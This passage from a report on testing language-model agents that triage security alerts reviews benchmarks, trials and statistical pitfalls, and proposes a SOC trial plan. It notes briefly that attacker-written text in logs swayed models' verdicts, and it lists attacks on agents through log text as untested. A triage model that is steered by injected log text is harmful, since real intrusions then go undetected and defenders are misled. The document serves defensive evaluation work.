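Nobody gave the agents this list, and the five simpler designs clearly did not follow it, since they dismissed many alerts from the two rules. AIDA may have investigated each alert properly, but its score on this sample cannot show that, because an agent that had merely come to treat web-server errors as suspicious would score about as well. On a working network, broken scripts and outdated links also cause "bad request" errors, so an agent would have to distinguish those errors from ones caused by attacks.

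The remaining five attack alerts are the better test of investigation, if the two rules match the two kinds of web-server probing as closely as their counts suggest. Three came from service scans, in which the attacker checks which services a machine offers, and AIDA missed all of them. The other two came from attempts to gain administrator rights, and AIDA missed one. Five alerts are too few to estimate recall, but the overall recall of 0.958 comes almost entirely from web-server probing.

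The harmless alerts are nearly as uniform. Successful mail logins, a generic alert and a notice about encrypted connections make up 981 of the 1,022. The sample therefore contains few of the odd but legitimate events that make triage difficult.

AIDA's instructions may explain some of its lead. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted them on 170 other alerts from the same four days, so the development and test alerts came from the same attack campaign. They told the strategist that for scans and similar events the alert itself is often the only signal, and that finding nothing else does not make the alert harmless. This advice is sensible, but it also fits the attacks that dominate the sample.

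A smaller experiment supports this explanation. On 300 of the alerts, 54 of them attacks, the strategist alone had an F1 of 0.917, against 0.952 for the full system, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The 95% interval for the difference in F1 includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the full system beats the strategist alone. Removing only the judge lowered the full system's F1 to 0.895, and the interval for that difference excludes zero, so the judge improves on letting the adversary decide.

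Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA, with its instructions unchanged, on a second recording from the same family of laboratory networks. The recording has 337 alerts, about 20 of them from attacks that included the upload of a malicious web program, password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the attack alerts and escalated two harmless ones. This is better evidence than the first result because the attacks were different and the developers had not tuned on them. But even if the alerts were independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for 19 out of 20 would be 75% to 99.9%, and they all came from one campaign. Tsegai and colleagues do not break down the attack alerts by rule or report the other designs' scores for this recording, so readers cannot tell whether a short list of rules would do as well.

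Before spending anything on a model, a tester can check whether rule names alone are enough to classify the alerts. The tester can list the rules that fire mostly on attacks in one campaign, then use that list to classify alerts from another. An agent should beat the list by a clear margin. The test set should also include alerts from rules that fire on both attacks and harmless activity, because the rule's name isn't enough to classify those.

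### Attacks that disappear from the queue

One attack can raise several alerts, so dismissing one of them doesn't necessarily lose the attack. Jérémy Canale counted both kinds of loss in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, a single-author study from November 2026. Canale simulated a company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure, with 26 types of attack and harmless activity that resembled them. Detectors reduced the simulated logs to 114 alerts, and a language model decided which to close:

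| Triage | False alarms a day | Alerts showing an attack that the model closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | none | none |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 (31%) |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms, and precision rose from 57% to 88%. They also removed between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks from the analysts' queue, so an evaluation that reported only the false-alarm and precision figures would make the models look successful despite this loss.

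Canale's complete system sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it was at least 90% confident that they were harmless. The detectors found 127 of 209 attacks in three simulated periods. Of those, 102 reached analysts whatever the model decided, and Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25. In three new periods, it lost four of 23 such attacks. The earlier result of no losses in 25 was compatible with a true loss rate of up to 14%.

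Overall recall was a poor measure of the model in this system because the model's verdict did not affect the outcome for four out of five detected attacks. Testers should separately report how many attacks depended on the model's verdict and how many of those the model missed.

The complete system detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had tuned the rules for, but only 17% (14 of 81) of attacks of held-out types. Canale attributes the drop mainly to the tuned detection rules.

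A team that tests only on attack types seen in training may also choose the version of a model that does worse on new ones. Canale trained a small open model on labelled alerts, then continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. On attack types that the model had trained on, the second stage cut wrongful closures from 26.9% to 15.6%. In another experiment, ten attack types were left out of training, and the second stage raised wrongful closures on those types from 36% to between 43% and 86% across six runs.

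The simulation supplied complete logs and about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company sees. Canale also ran the detection methods on 58 days of real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a hired team. With a limit of 100 false alarms a day, the methods detected that team's activity only once. The records come from a single source, so the system could not combine evidence from several sources, its main strength in the simulation. The result is weak evidence about the language model, but it shows how much the simulation differed from this network.

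Text that an attacker can write into logs also swayed the models' verdicts.

### How other benchmarks differ

*SecAlertBench* has the most realistic alerts, 8,322 of them collected from the SOCs of three large companies. They cover 241 alert types, and 2,496 are labelled as attacks. Across 16 models, recall averaged 79.7% and the false-positive rate averaged 44.1%. At those rates, if one alert in 1,000 were a real attack, analysts would receive about 550 harmless alerts for each attack caught.

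The reported average F1 of 70.9% also depends on the mix of attacks and benign alerts in the test set. The example command published with the data draws 1,000 of each, and the average rates give an F1 of about 71% on such a balanced set. With the dataset's own 30% share of attacks, they would give about 56%.

The makers removed the times and replaced the addresses with random ones to protect the companies, so a model can read each alert but cannot look for what else happened on the same machine that day. A single average can't replace their separate tests of consistency and reasoning. Their published example of an attack is an attempt to exploit the Log4Shell flaw, and the server returned "bad request". A SOC that counts only successful attacks would label it differently.

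A larger test set is not necessarily more varied. *SALAD* (2026) has 2,778,424 labelled alerts, but all of them derive from CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, so they represent the same few attack runs in a new format. SIR-Bench has a milder version of this problem. A language model wrote variations on the 129 patterns to produce its 794 cases, about six per pattern. If verdicts on cases from the same pattern have a correlation of 0.5, the 794 cases carry about as much information as 220 independent ones.

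SIR-Bench also contains a far larger share of attacks than a real alert queue. Begimher and colleagues write that its 40% share of harmless cases approximates production alerts, but the Illinois SOC described earlier traced one alert in 13,000 to a successful attack. Begimher and colleagues' agent wrongly escalated 85 of the 319 harmless cases. They compare it with human analysts, who usually catch 85% to 90% of attacks, but that range comes from operational records, not from analysts working on the same cases.

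Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, tested models on the logs of individual machines. Their benchmark, AuditBench, has 51 scenarios, 25 of which test triage. They took some from their own virtual machines and others from a public DARPA recording. Five of the harmless scenarios come from false alarms that an existing detector raised, so they are closer to the alerts that analysts would see.

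The researchers cut long logs into blocks and count an attack as caught if a model flags any of its blocks, so models get several chances to catch each attack. Every flagged block from a harmless scenario counts as a false alarm. On the DARPA recording, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught all five attacks but also flagged 116 of 145 harmless blocks. A program that flagged 80% of blocks at random would catch all five attacks about 99% of the time, so Gemini's perfect recall is no evidence that it recognised them. GPT-5 also caught all five but flagged only 12 harmless blocks. Random flagging at that rate would catch all five less than 1% of the time.

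Results also changed with the data and the prompt. Llama 4 Maverick made no errors on the virtual machine data but flagged 24 of the 145 harmless blocks in the DARPA recording. Some prompt changes helped one model and hurt another, so Anand and colleagues caution against using the benchmark to rank models. When a model correctly identified an attack, its explanation usually described the main steps accurately. The models' false alarms often came from unusual file or program names and from high volumes of activity.

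In *Cyber Defense Benchmark*, Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (2026) gave models a database of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records but no alert, and asked for the exact times of malicious events. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of these events on average. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events for every attack tactic (a broad aim such as stealing passwords or moving to another machine). Claude Opus 4.6 reached that threshold for five of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none.

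The score depends heavily on the unit being counted. MSSP Alert, a trade publication, reports an average success rate of 46% for the same model, against a pass mark of 50%. That is probably an average over tactics, while 3.8% is the share of individual events. Neither figure measures how many attacks an analyst would have noticed. The labels also come from detection rules, so a model gets no credit for finding a malicious event that the rules missed.

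Some well-known security benchmarks do not test triage. According to Tsegai and colleagues, ExCyTIn-Bench has agents answer investigation questions by querying security logs, and CyberSOCEval tests malware analysis and reasoning about threat reports. Neither tests the decision to dismiss or escalate an alert, so neither has a base rate or a false-positive rate for triage. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reviews four popular benchmarks for language models and argues that they miss what matters to defenders.

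The tests that do involve alerts or logs differ in nearly every respect that affects a score:

| Test | Cases | Source | Share that are attacks | What counts towards the score | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH, by Tsegai and colleagues | 1,247 alerts | One laboratory campaign | 18% | Verdict, with searches logged | GPT-4.1; five open models on a subset |
| *SecAlertBench* | 8,322 alerts | Three companies' SOCs | 30% | Verdict; consistency and reasoning separately | 16 models |
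| SIR-Bench, by Begimher and colleagues | 794 cases | 129 real incident patterns, replayed | 60% | Verdict and novel findings | One agent, on an unnamed model |
| AuditBench triage, by Anand and colleagues | 25 scenarios | Virtual machines and a DARPA recording | 40% | Verdict on blocks of log | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark, by Chona and colleagues | 26 campaigns | Recorded attacks, replayed | Not applicable | Times of malicious events | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and 3.1, Kimi K2.5 |
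| Alert analysis, by Elastic | 3 prompts | One simulated intrusion | 100% | Verdict, quality of answer and use of tools | 40 hosted models, plus open ones |

### What is known about the newest models

Most of these results are for models that newer ones have replaced, so a low score for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 doesn't show that current models would fail. But newer or larger models don't always do better. When Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on five open models, Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), matched GPT-4.1 with an F1 of 0.952, while GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, scored 0.717.

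Canale's study covers Gemini 4, but few other tests include models from late 2026. Elastic's table of 40 hosted models does. For alert analysis, 15 of them score 9 out of 10, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 7, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 4, the same as GPT-5.2. Elastic does not recommend a model for any task on which it scores 5 or less.

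These scores can't show which model is best at triage, because each is based on three prompts about the same intrusion. The intrusion is real within the simulation, so a model that called every alert malicious would reach the correct verdict each time. The tie at 9 may mean the test is too easy to separate good models. A low score is hard to interpret because it reflects both the verdict and the choice of tools. Elastic's developers found that the ranking changed from one security task to another, which is a good reason to test models on the exact task a SOC wants to automate.

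Elastic also reports that, in its own SOC, the share of agent verdicts that matched the analysts' reasons for closing cases rose from 60% to 92% after engineers gave the agents more context, without changing the model. That context included how analysts had closed cases from the same rule in the previous 30 days. If analysts had closed 48 of the last 50 cases as false alarms, an agent that always copied the usual answer would agree with them 96% of the time without investigating anything, and would miss both exceptions.

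The analysts also see the agent's verdict before they decide, and can accept it and close the case with one click, so some of the agreement may come from analysts following the agent. The 92% agreement is useful evidence that analysts now find the verdicts worth reading, which they did not before. To measure whether the verdicts are correct, the SOC would need analysts to judge a sample of alerts without seeing the agent's verdicts.

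## Running a trial that can support a claim

A SOC has to test a system on its own network to find out how well it handles the alerts there. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day, and on average one comes from a real attack. It wants a triage agent to close harmless alerts without a person seeing them. The table sets out a trial for this SOC, assuming that reading an alert properly takes ten minutes and staging an attack takes two hours. The model fees are based on the figure of about $0.11 per alert that Tsegai and colleagues report.

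| Step | Work | Cost | Failure it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim | Fix the version, threshold, network, attack families and alert budget | 16 staff hours | A claim that nobody can test |
| Replay | Run the agent on 14,000 recorded alerts | 40 hours, $1,500 in fees | More false alarms than analysts can read |
| Shadow mode | Run it on 14,000 live alerts over two weeks | 48 hours, $1,500 in fees | Late logs, failed searches, outages |
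| Staged attacks | Launch 29 attacks in each of four families | 232 hours | Missed attacks |
| Audit | Read 300 randomly chosen dismissals | 50 hours | Careless investigations |
| Retest | Launch 20 new attacks and repeat the replay | 40 hours and $1,500 a month | Performance that declines over time |

The first five steps take about 390 staff hours, or ten weeks' work for one person. A trial of a network detector follows the same steps, with flows in place of alerts.

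### Writing down the claim

The claim might be that one fixed version of the agent will escalate at least 90% of attack runs in each of four families and will escalate no more than 30 harmless alerts a day. The families are password guessing, web attacks, data theft, and malware that contacts its controller. Thirty alerts take five hours to read and correspond to a false-positive rate of 3%.

The SOC must also decide whether a blocked attack counts as an attack. On the Illinois centre's alerts, precision depended heavily on this choice. If the SOC makes these choices after seeing the results, someone can pick the threshold, unit or definition that makes the system look best.

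### Replay and shadow mode

The SOC next runs the agent on two weeks of its own recorded alerts. An engineer has to restore the SIEM to what it held when each alert arrived, because later records and analysts' closing notes would reveal the answer. If the agent has a threshold, the SOC should set it using older recordings.

Nearly all the alerts are harmless, so the share that the agent escalates is close to its false-positive rate. The SOC can therefore estimate that rate without labels. An agent that escalates 10% of alerts would send analysts about 100 a day, and the SOC can reject it before staging any attacks.

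Published false-positive rates can't replace this step, because they depend on the mix of alerts. The agent that Begimher and colleagues tested wrongly escalated 17% of harmless misconfiguration cases and 39% of harmless password-guessing cases.

A replay can't show what happens when logs arrive late or a search times out. The agent therefore spends two more weeks in shadow mode, judging live alerts while analysts work as before without seeing its verdicts.

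Suppose the agent escalates 280 of the 13,986 harmless alerts, or 2.0%. The 95% interval is 1.8% to 2.2%, so two weeks of alerts are enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.2 points. If the alerts are clustered, with a design effect of 10, the margin grows to about 0.7 points, but the upper end of the interval is still under the 3% limit.

Someone then has to read every escalated alert to see which were real. The analysts' ordinary decisions can't serve as ground truth. Properly reading a day's 1,000 alerts would take 167 hours, so most closures must be quick judgements.

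The two weeks provide much less evidence about recall. They bring only about 14 real attacks, and by chance the number could be as low as 7 or as high as 22. If the agent escalated all 14, the strongest claim the result would support is that recall is at least 80%. Several of the attacks could also belong to one campaign, and the SOC knows only about those that somebody noticed.

### Staging the attacks

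Staged attacks have to supply the rest of the evidence on recall. A claim of 90% recall overall requires the system to detect 29 independent attacks without a miss, in the proportions the SOC expects to face. That set might include only two or three attacks from one family, so claiming 90% recall for each of the four families takes 29 attacks per family, or 116 in total.

People who did not build or configure the system should choose and launch the attacks, because builders tend to prepare for the attacks they expect, as the StealthCup organisers did. Hours, machines and settings should vary between runs so that the system can't use them to recognise attacks. The attacking team should log when each run began, what it did and whether it succeeded. Managers need to know about the trial so that nobody shuts down a server over a staged attack, but the analysts shouldn't know when to expect one.

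A triage agent can judge only the attacks that raise an alert. If the SOC's detectors catch 80% of staged data thefts, the team has to stage about 37 for 29 to reach the agent. The SOC should report both the number staged and the number that reached the agent, because a theft does the same harm whether the detectors miss it or the agent dismisses it.

Even an agent with a true recall of 99% in every family would get through all four families without a miss only 31% of the time. A design that allows one miss in 46 attacks per family supports the same 90% claim and raises the agent's chance of passing to 72%. This design needs 184 attacks and 368 staff hours, and the SOC has to choose between the two designs before the first attack.

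### Why an audit of dismissals misleads

Counting the attacks in a random sample of the alerts that the agent dismissed is not a full substitute for staging attacks. If auditors read 3,000 dismissals and find no attack, they can conclude only, by the rule of three, that attacks make up less than 0.1% of all dismissals, with 95% confidence.

That sounds excellent, but the base rate is also 0.1%. If the agent dismissed every alert, attacks would still make up only 0.1% of its dismissals, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none about 5% of the time. For base rate b, recall R and false-positive rate F:

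share of attacks among dismissals = b × (1 − R) / (b × (1 − R) + (1 − b) × (1 − F))

With a base rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 2%, this gives:

| True recall | Attacks among dismissals | Chance that 3,000 dismissals contain none |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.102% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.051% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.010% | 74% |
| 99% | 0.001% | 97% |

An agent that misses half of all attacks would therefore pass this audit about one time in five. To support a claim of 90% recall, auditors would have to read about 29,400 dismissals without finding an attack. The agent produces that many dismissals in a month, and reading them would take 4,900 hours.

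Counting the attacks that the agent escalated helps a little. If it escalated 13 real attacks in the two weeks, and the auditors found none in 3,000 of its 13,700 dismissals, the dismissals nobody read could still include up to 12 attacks. Recall could then be as low as 52%.

A small audit can still measure how carefully the agent investigates, because faulty investigations are probably much more common than missed attacks. If none of 300 dismissals depended on a failed search or a misread log, such faults affect fewer than about 1% of dismissals. Auditors make mistakes too, so the SOC should mix some alerts from staged attacks into the dismissals they review and report how many the auditors recognise.

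Audits are more informative where the base rate is higher. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a classifier at the security company Sophos that learned from analysts' past decisions. Over six months it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. To check it, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts the classifier would otherwise have closed, drawn from every alert category. The reported false-negative rate was 1.36%.

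In the study's six-month dataset, analysts judged 13% of alerts worth investigating, more than 100 times the base rate in the worked plan. At that rate, an audit of a few thousand alerts would expose a system that dismissed everything. A miss here is a dismissed alert that an analyst would have investigated, which is not always an attack.

The 1.36% figure also needs careful interpretation. If it is the share of closed alerts that deserved investigation, as the sampling suggests, the classifier missed about 9,900 such alerts in that dataset, compared with 161,886 that analysts investigated, and its recall would be about 94%. But Turcotte and colleagues found that in all but two cases the same security event raised other alerts that the classifier got right. Both exceptions came from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

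### Stopping and retesting

The SOC should keep to the planned number of attacks and not add more after a miss. It can stop early if the trial causes harm, or if the agent has already missed more attacks than the plan allows. In the second case, though, finishing the planned attacks in that family would show how low the agent's recall is.

After changing the model, prompt or detection rules, the SOC can easily replay the stored alerts and staged attacks as a regression test, but it needs a new trial to support the claim for the changed system.

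Performance can also fall when nobody has changed the system. In *Toward a Reliable Evaluation of Machine Learning Schemes for Network-Based Intrusion Detection*, Viegas, Santin and Tedeschi (2023) trained a random forest on traffic recorded in January 2007 on a link between Japan and the United States, then tested it on traffic from the following ten years. Its true-positive rate fell by 20% within a month and by half within five months. The labels came from MAWILab and have the weaknesses already described, but a fall this fast is a good reason to retest every month.

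Five new staged attacks per family would be enough to reveal such a collapse, because an agent whose recall had dropped to 50% would catch all five only 3% of the time. They would not reliably reveal a smaller decline, because an agent with 85% recall would still catch all five 44% of the time.

### What field trials have measured

Published field trials have mostly measured time saved or agreement with analysts. At a workshop in February 2026, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou presented *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, which describes a small test of a language-model agent in a university SOC. The two researchers who built the agent also worked there as entry-level analysts. They processed each of eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and alternated the order.

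The researchers report a time saving of about 40%, but the totals in their table, 105 minutes by hand and 68 with the agent, give about 35%. The saving was 56% on the four tickets they first did by hand and only 4% on the four they first did with the agent, because whoever repeats a ticket already knows the answer. Comparing only first attempts avoids this problem. First attempts averaged 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, but each average comes from only four tickets, and the two sets contained different tickets. The researchers acknowledge the small scale and their own possible bias. They did not report how often the verdicts were right.

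In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), Banstola, Irving and colleagues then studied how other analysts used such an agent. Six analysts in a university SOC ran 108 tickets through it between late April and the end of July 2026. They reused text from its draft report in 98 tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 72 (67%).

Many of the disagreements came from local knowledge. Of the 40 alerts the agent rated as uncertain, analysts closed 26 as benign. Fifteen of those came from one rule, which fires on a type of network tunnel that students often set up on their own devices.

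In seven tickets the agent called the alert malicious and the analyst called it benign, and the researchers found only one of these to be a clear error by the agent. The agent never cleared an alert that the analyst considered malicious. But the analysts could see the agent's draft when they decided. They also chose which tickets to give it, and the prompt and model changed during the study. The 67% therefore measures agreement on selected tickets, not accuracy.

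A randomised trial at Microsoft found that showing verdicts to analysts can greatly affect their decisions. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts sorted e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. A control group worked without Microsoft's phishing triage agent. Another group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the e-mails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. The remaining analysts got the same order but were unaware of the agent.

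The agent judged all 93 e-mails in the collection correctly, but only 11 of them were malicious. In Microsoft's large random samples, its precision and recall were about 80%. An agent with 80% recall would catch all 11 about 9% of the time, so the perfect score could have been luck.

The agent had made no mistakes to study, so Bono attached wrong verdicts to a few e-mails. Analysts who saw a "not malicious" verdict on a malicious e-mail missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. This is the best evidence for hiding verdicts in shadow mode.

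Bono's main result is that the agent let analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute. That figure assumes the agent's perfect accuracy on the 93 e-mails, and that analysts never see the e-mails it clears. With 80% precision and recall, and 20% of e-mails malicious, the gain was 3.1 times. At that accuracy, analysts using the agent found 70% of malicious e-mails, against 79% for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but a loss is expected because the agent passes on 80% of malicious e-mails and analysts confirm 88% of those, which gives 70%.

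Microsoft has also published GUIDE, the largest public collection of real security incidents. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes it as 1.6 million alerts from 6,100 organisations over two weeks, grouped into one million incidents. Analysts at those organisations graded each incident as a true positive, a false positive or a benign positive (an informational incident).

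The same paper presents a random forest that recommends such grades to customers. In one region's test, the model graded 220 of 1,149 true positives (19%) as harmless. Freitas and Gharib call this error rare, at 2.4%, because they divide by all 9,160 incidents in the test. About 81% of the model's errors involved the benign-positive grade, which they attribute to the lack of a standard definition.

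The GUIDE incidents were split at random into training and test sets, which may have inflated the scores. The live product shows a recommendation only when it is expected to be right 90% of the time, which covers 41% of incidents. Users responded positively to 89% of the recommendations, but they had seen each recommendation before judging it. GUIDE is useful for practising a replay on varied, realistic incidents, but a score on it measures agreement with analysts at other organisations, who may define an attack differently.

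### What independent tests score

Organisations that can't run their own trial often turn to independent tests. For years the best known was ATT&CK Evaluations, from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Its testers imitate the methods of known hacking groups step by step. For each step, they record whether the product showed nothing, raw data or an explanation of what was happening. MITRE publishes these records without ranking the products.

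The many steps in a MITRE evaluation round come from a few campaigns, so the round tests far fewer independent attacks than steps. MITRE added some harmless activity in 2024 to check for false alarms, but a short script isn't enough to estimate the false-positive rate on a working network.

Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, reports that the number of vendors taking part in MITRE's testing programme fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. MITRE's technology chief, Charles Clancy, conceded that the 2025 test may have been too hard. In February 2026 MITRE set up an advisory council for the wider ATT&CK programme.

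A British company, SE Labs, launched a rival test called PIVOT in September 2026. Its testers follow whole attacks to see whether a product detects them, stops them, or detects them but lets them continue. Vendors taking part include CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos. AV-Comparatives also continues to run its own test, which 11 of 14 products passed in 2026, according to the press release *Toughest Test Yet* (2026). A buyer can't learn from a pass mark alone how many attacks a product missed or how many false alarms it raised.

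NIST's 2003 report, *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*, lists what a test should measure, including the range of attacks covered, the probabilities of detection and false alarm, resistance to attacks on the detector itself, performance under heavy traffic, and the ability to recognise new attacks. It also compares tests that use no background traffic, real traffic, traffic with private details removed, and simulated traffic. The report predates language-model agents, so it doesn't cover how an agent searches for evidence.

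| Scheme | What it scores | What it leaves out | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations | Visibility of each attack step | Recall over many independent attacks; false alarms on the buyer's network | Running, with fewer vendors |
| SE Labs PIVOT | Whether a product detected or stopped each attack | The buyer's own traffic and alert budget | Results due in January 2027 |
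| NIST's 2003 report | Nothing itself; it lists what testers should measure | Triage agents | A reference, with no test programme attached |

These tests can help a buyer decide which products to try first. A SOC can also take ideas from them for its own staged attacks, as long as it changes the details that vendors may have prepared for.

### Cost, privacy and missing ground truth

A small SOC may not have 390 hours to spare. The order of the steps already limits the time spent on a bad system, which can fail the replay within a week. The SOC can also narrow the claim to password guessing alone, which needs 29 staged attacks and 58 hours, and keep sending every other kind of alert to people. It could also insert recorded attack logs into the SIEM instead of launching attacks. This takes less time but doesn't test the detectors, and the SOC would need to check the inserted records for shortcuts.

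The size of the trial should depend on what the SOC will let the agent do. In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) simulated the costs and savings of language models in SOCs, including the time people spend checking answers and redoing work. Most configurations lost money. For the most accurate models under low uncertainty, full autonomy raised the investment that the savings could justify from about 10% of a SOC's operating costs to 80–90%.

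The largest savings come from letting a model close alerts without anyone reading them, and this use most needs evidence on recall. An agent that only sorts the queue or drafts reports can start with a smaller trial because people still decide every case. Even so, the errors Bono planted show that an agent's verdicts can mislead those people.

Privacy limits where a trial can run and what the testers can publish. In the study by Banstola, Irving and colleagues, the models ran on a machine inside the SOC, and the agent could read records but not change them. The researchers could not release the tickets, logs or code because they would reveal where the SOC's detection was weak. An organisation in this position can invite an outside assessor to work on site and publish only the counts.

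However, Casoria and colleagues found that at typical alert volumes, the hardware for running models locally cost more than it saved. Organisations can also share attack scripts, which contain no private traffic.

The lack of a complete list of real attacks is harder to overcome. A SOC can replay the alerts from its past confirmed incidents, but there will usually be few of them. A shadow trial with hidden verdicts allows a rough estimate, because the analysts and the agent then search for the same attacks independently. Suppose the analysts find 12 attacks and the agent finds 10, including 8 of the analysts' 12. The agent's estimated recall is 8/12, or 67%, and the estimated total number of attacks is:

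12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The analysts and the agent found 14 different attacks between them, so about one probably escaped both. This estimate, made by capture-recapture, assumes that attacks the analysts miss are no harder for the agent to find than those they catch. In practice both will tend to miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably higher than estimated and the true recall lower. Only staged attacks avoid this bias, and only for the kinds of attack the team thought to stage.

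### What a test report must state

Readers need the following information from the report to check a claim or apply it to another network. The example entries are fictional and continue the worked plan.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Agent version, model, prompt, tools and threshold, unchanged since 1 March |
| Claim | At least 90% recall in each of four families; at most 30 false alarms a day |
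| Network and dates | Head office, 14,000 live alerts, 2 to 15 March |
| What counts as an attack | Every staged run, and every real intrusion that got past the firewall |
| What counts as caught | The agent escalates at least one alert from the run |
| Base rate | 14 real attacks known in 14,000 alerts |
| False alarms | 280 of 13,986 harmless alerts: 2.0% (1.8% to 2.2%), or 20 a day |
| Precision on this network | 13 of 293 escalations, or 4% |
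| Recall by family | Password guessing, data theft and malware: 29 of 29 each, at least 90%. Web attacks: 28 of 29, at least 85%, so the claim fails for this family |
| Attacks that raised no alert | 24 of 140 staged runs |
| Who staged the attacks | An outside team that had no part in building or configuring the agent |
| Separation from training | No alert from this network or these attack runs in training or tuning |
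| Source of the labels | Two analysts who did not see the agent's verdicts and who recognised 18 of 20 staged attacks |
| Consistency | A second run on the same alerts changed 1.5% of verdicts |
| Audit of dismissals | 300 at random: no attacks, two failed searches |
| Not tested | Sabotage by employees; attacks on the agent through text in logs |
| Valid until | 15 April, or the next change to the model, prompt or rules |
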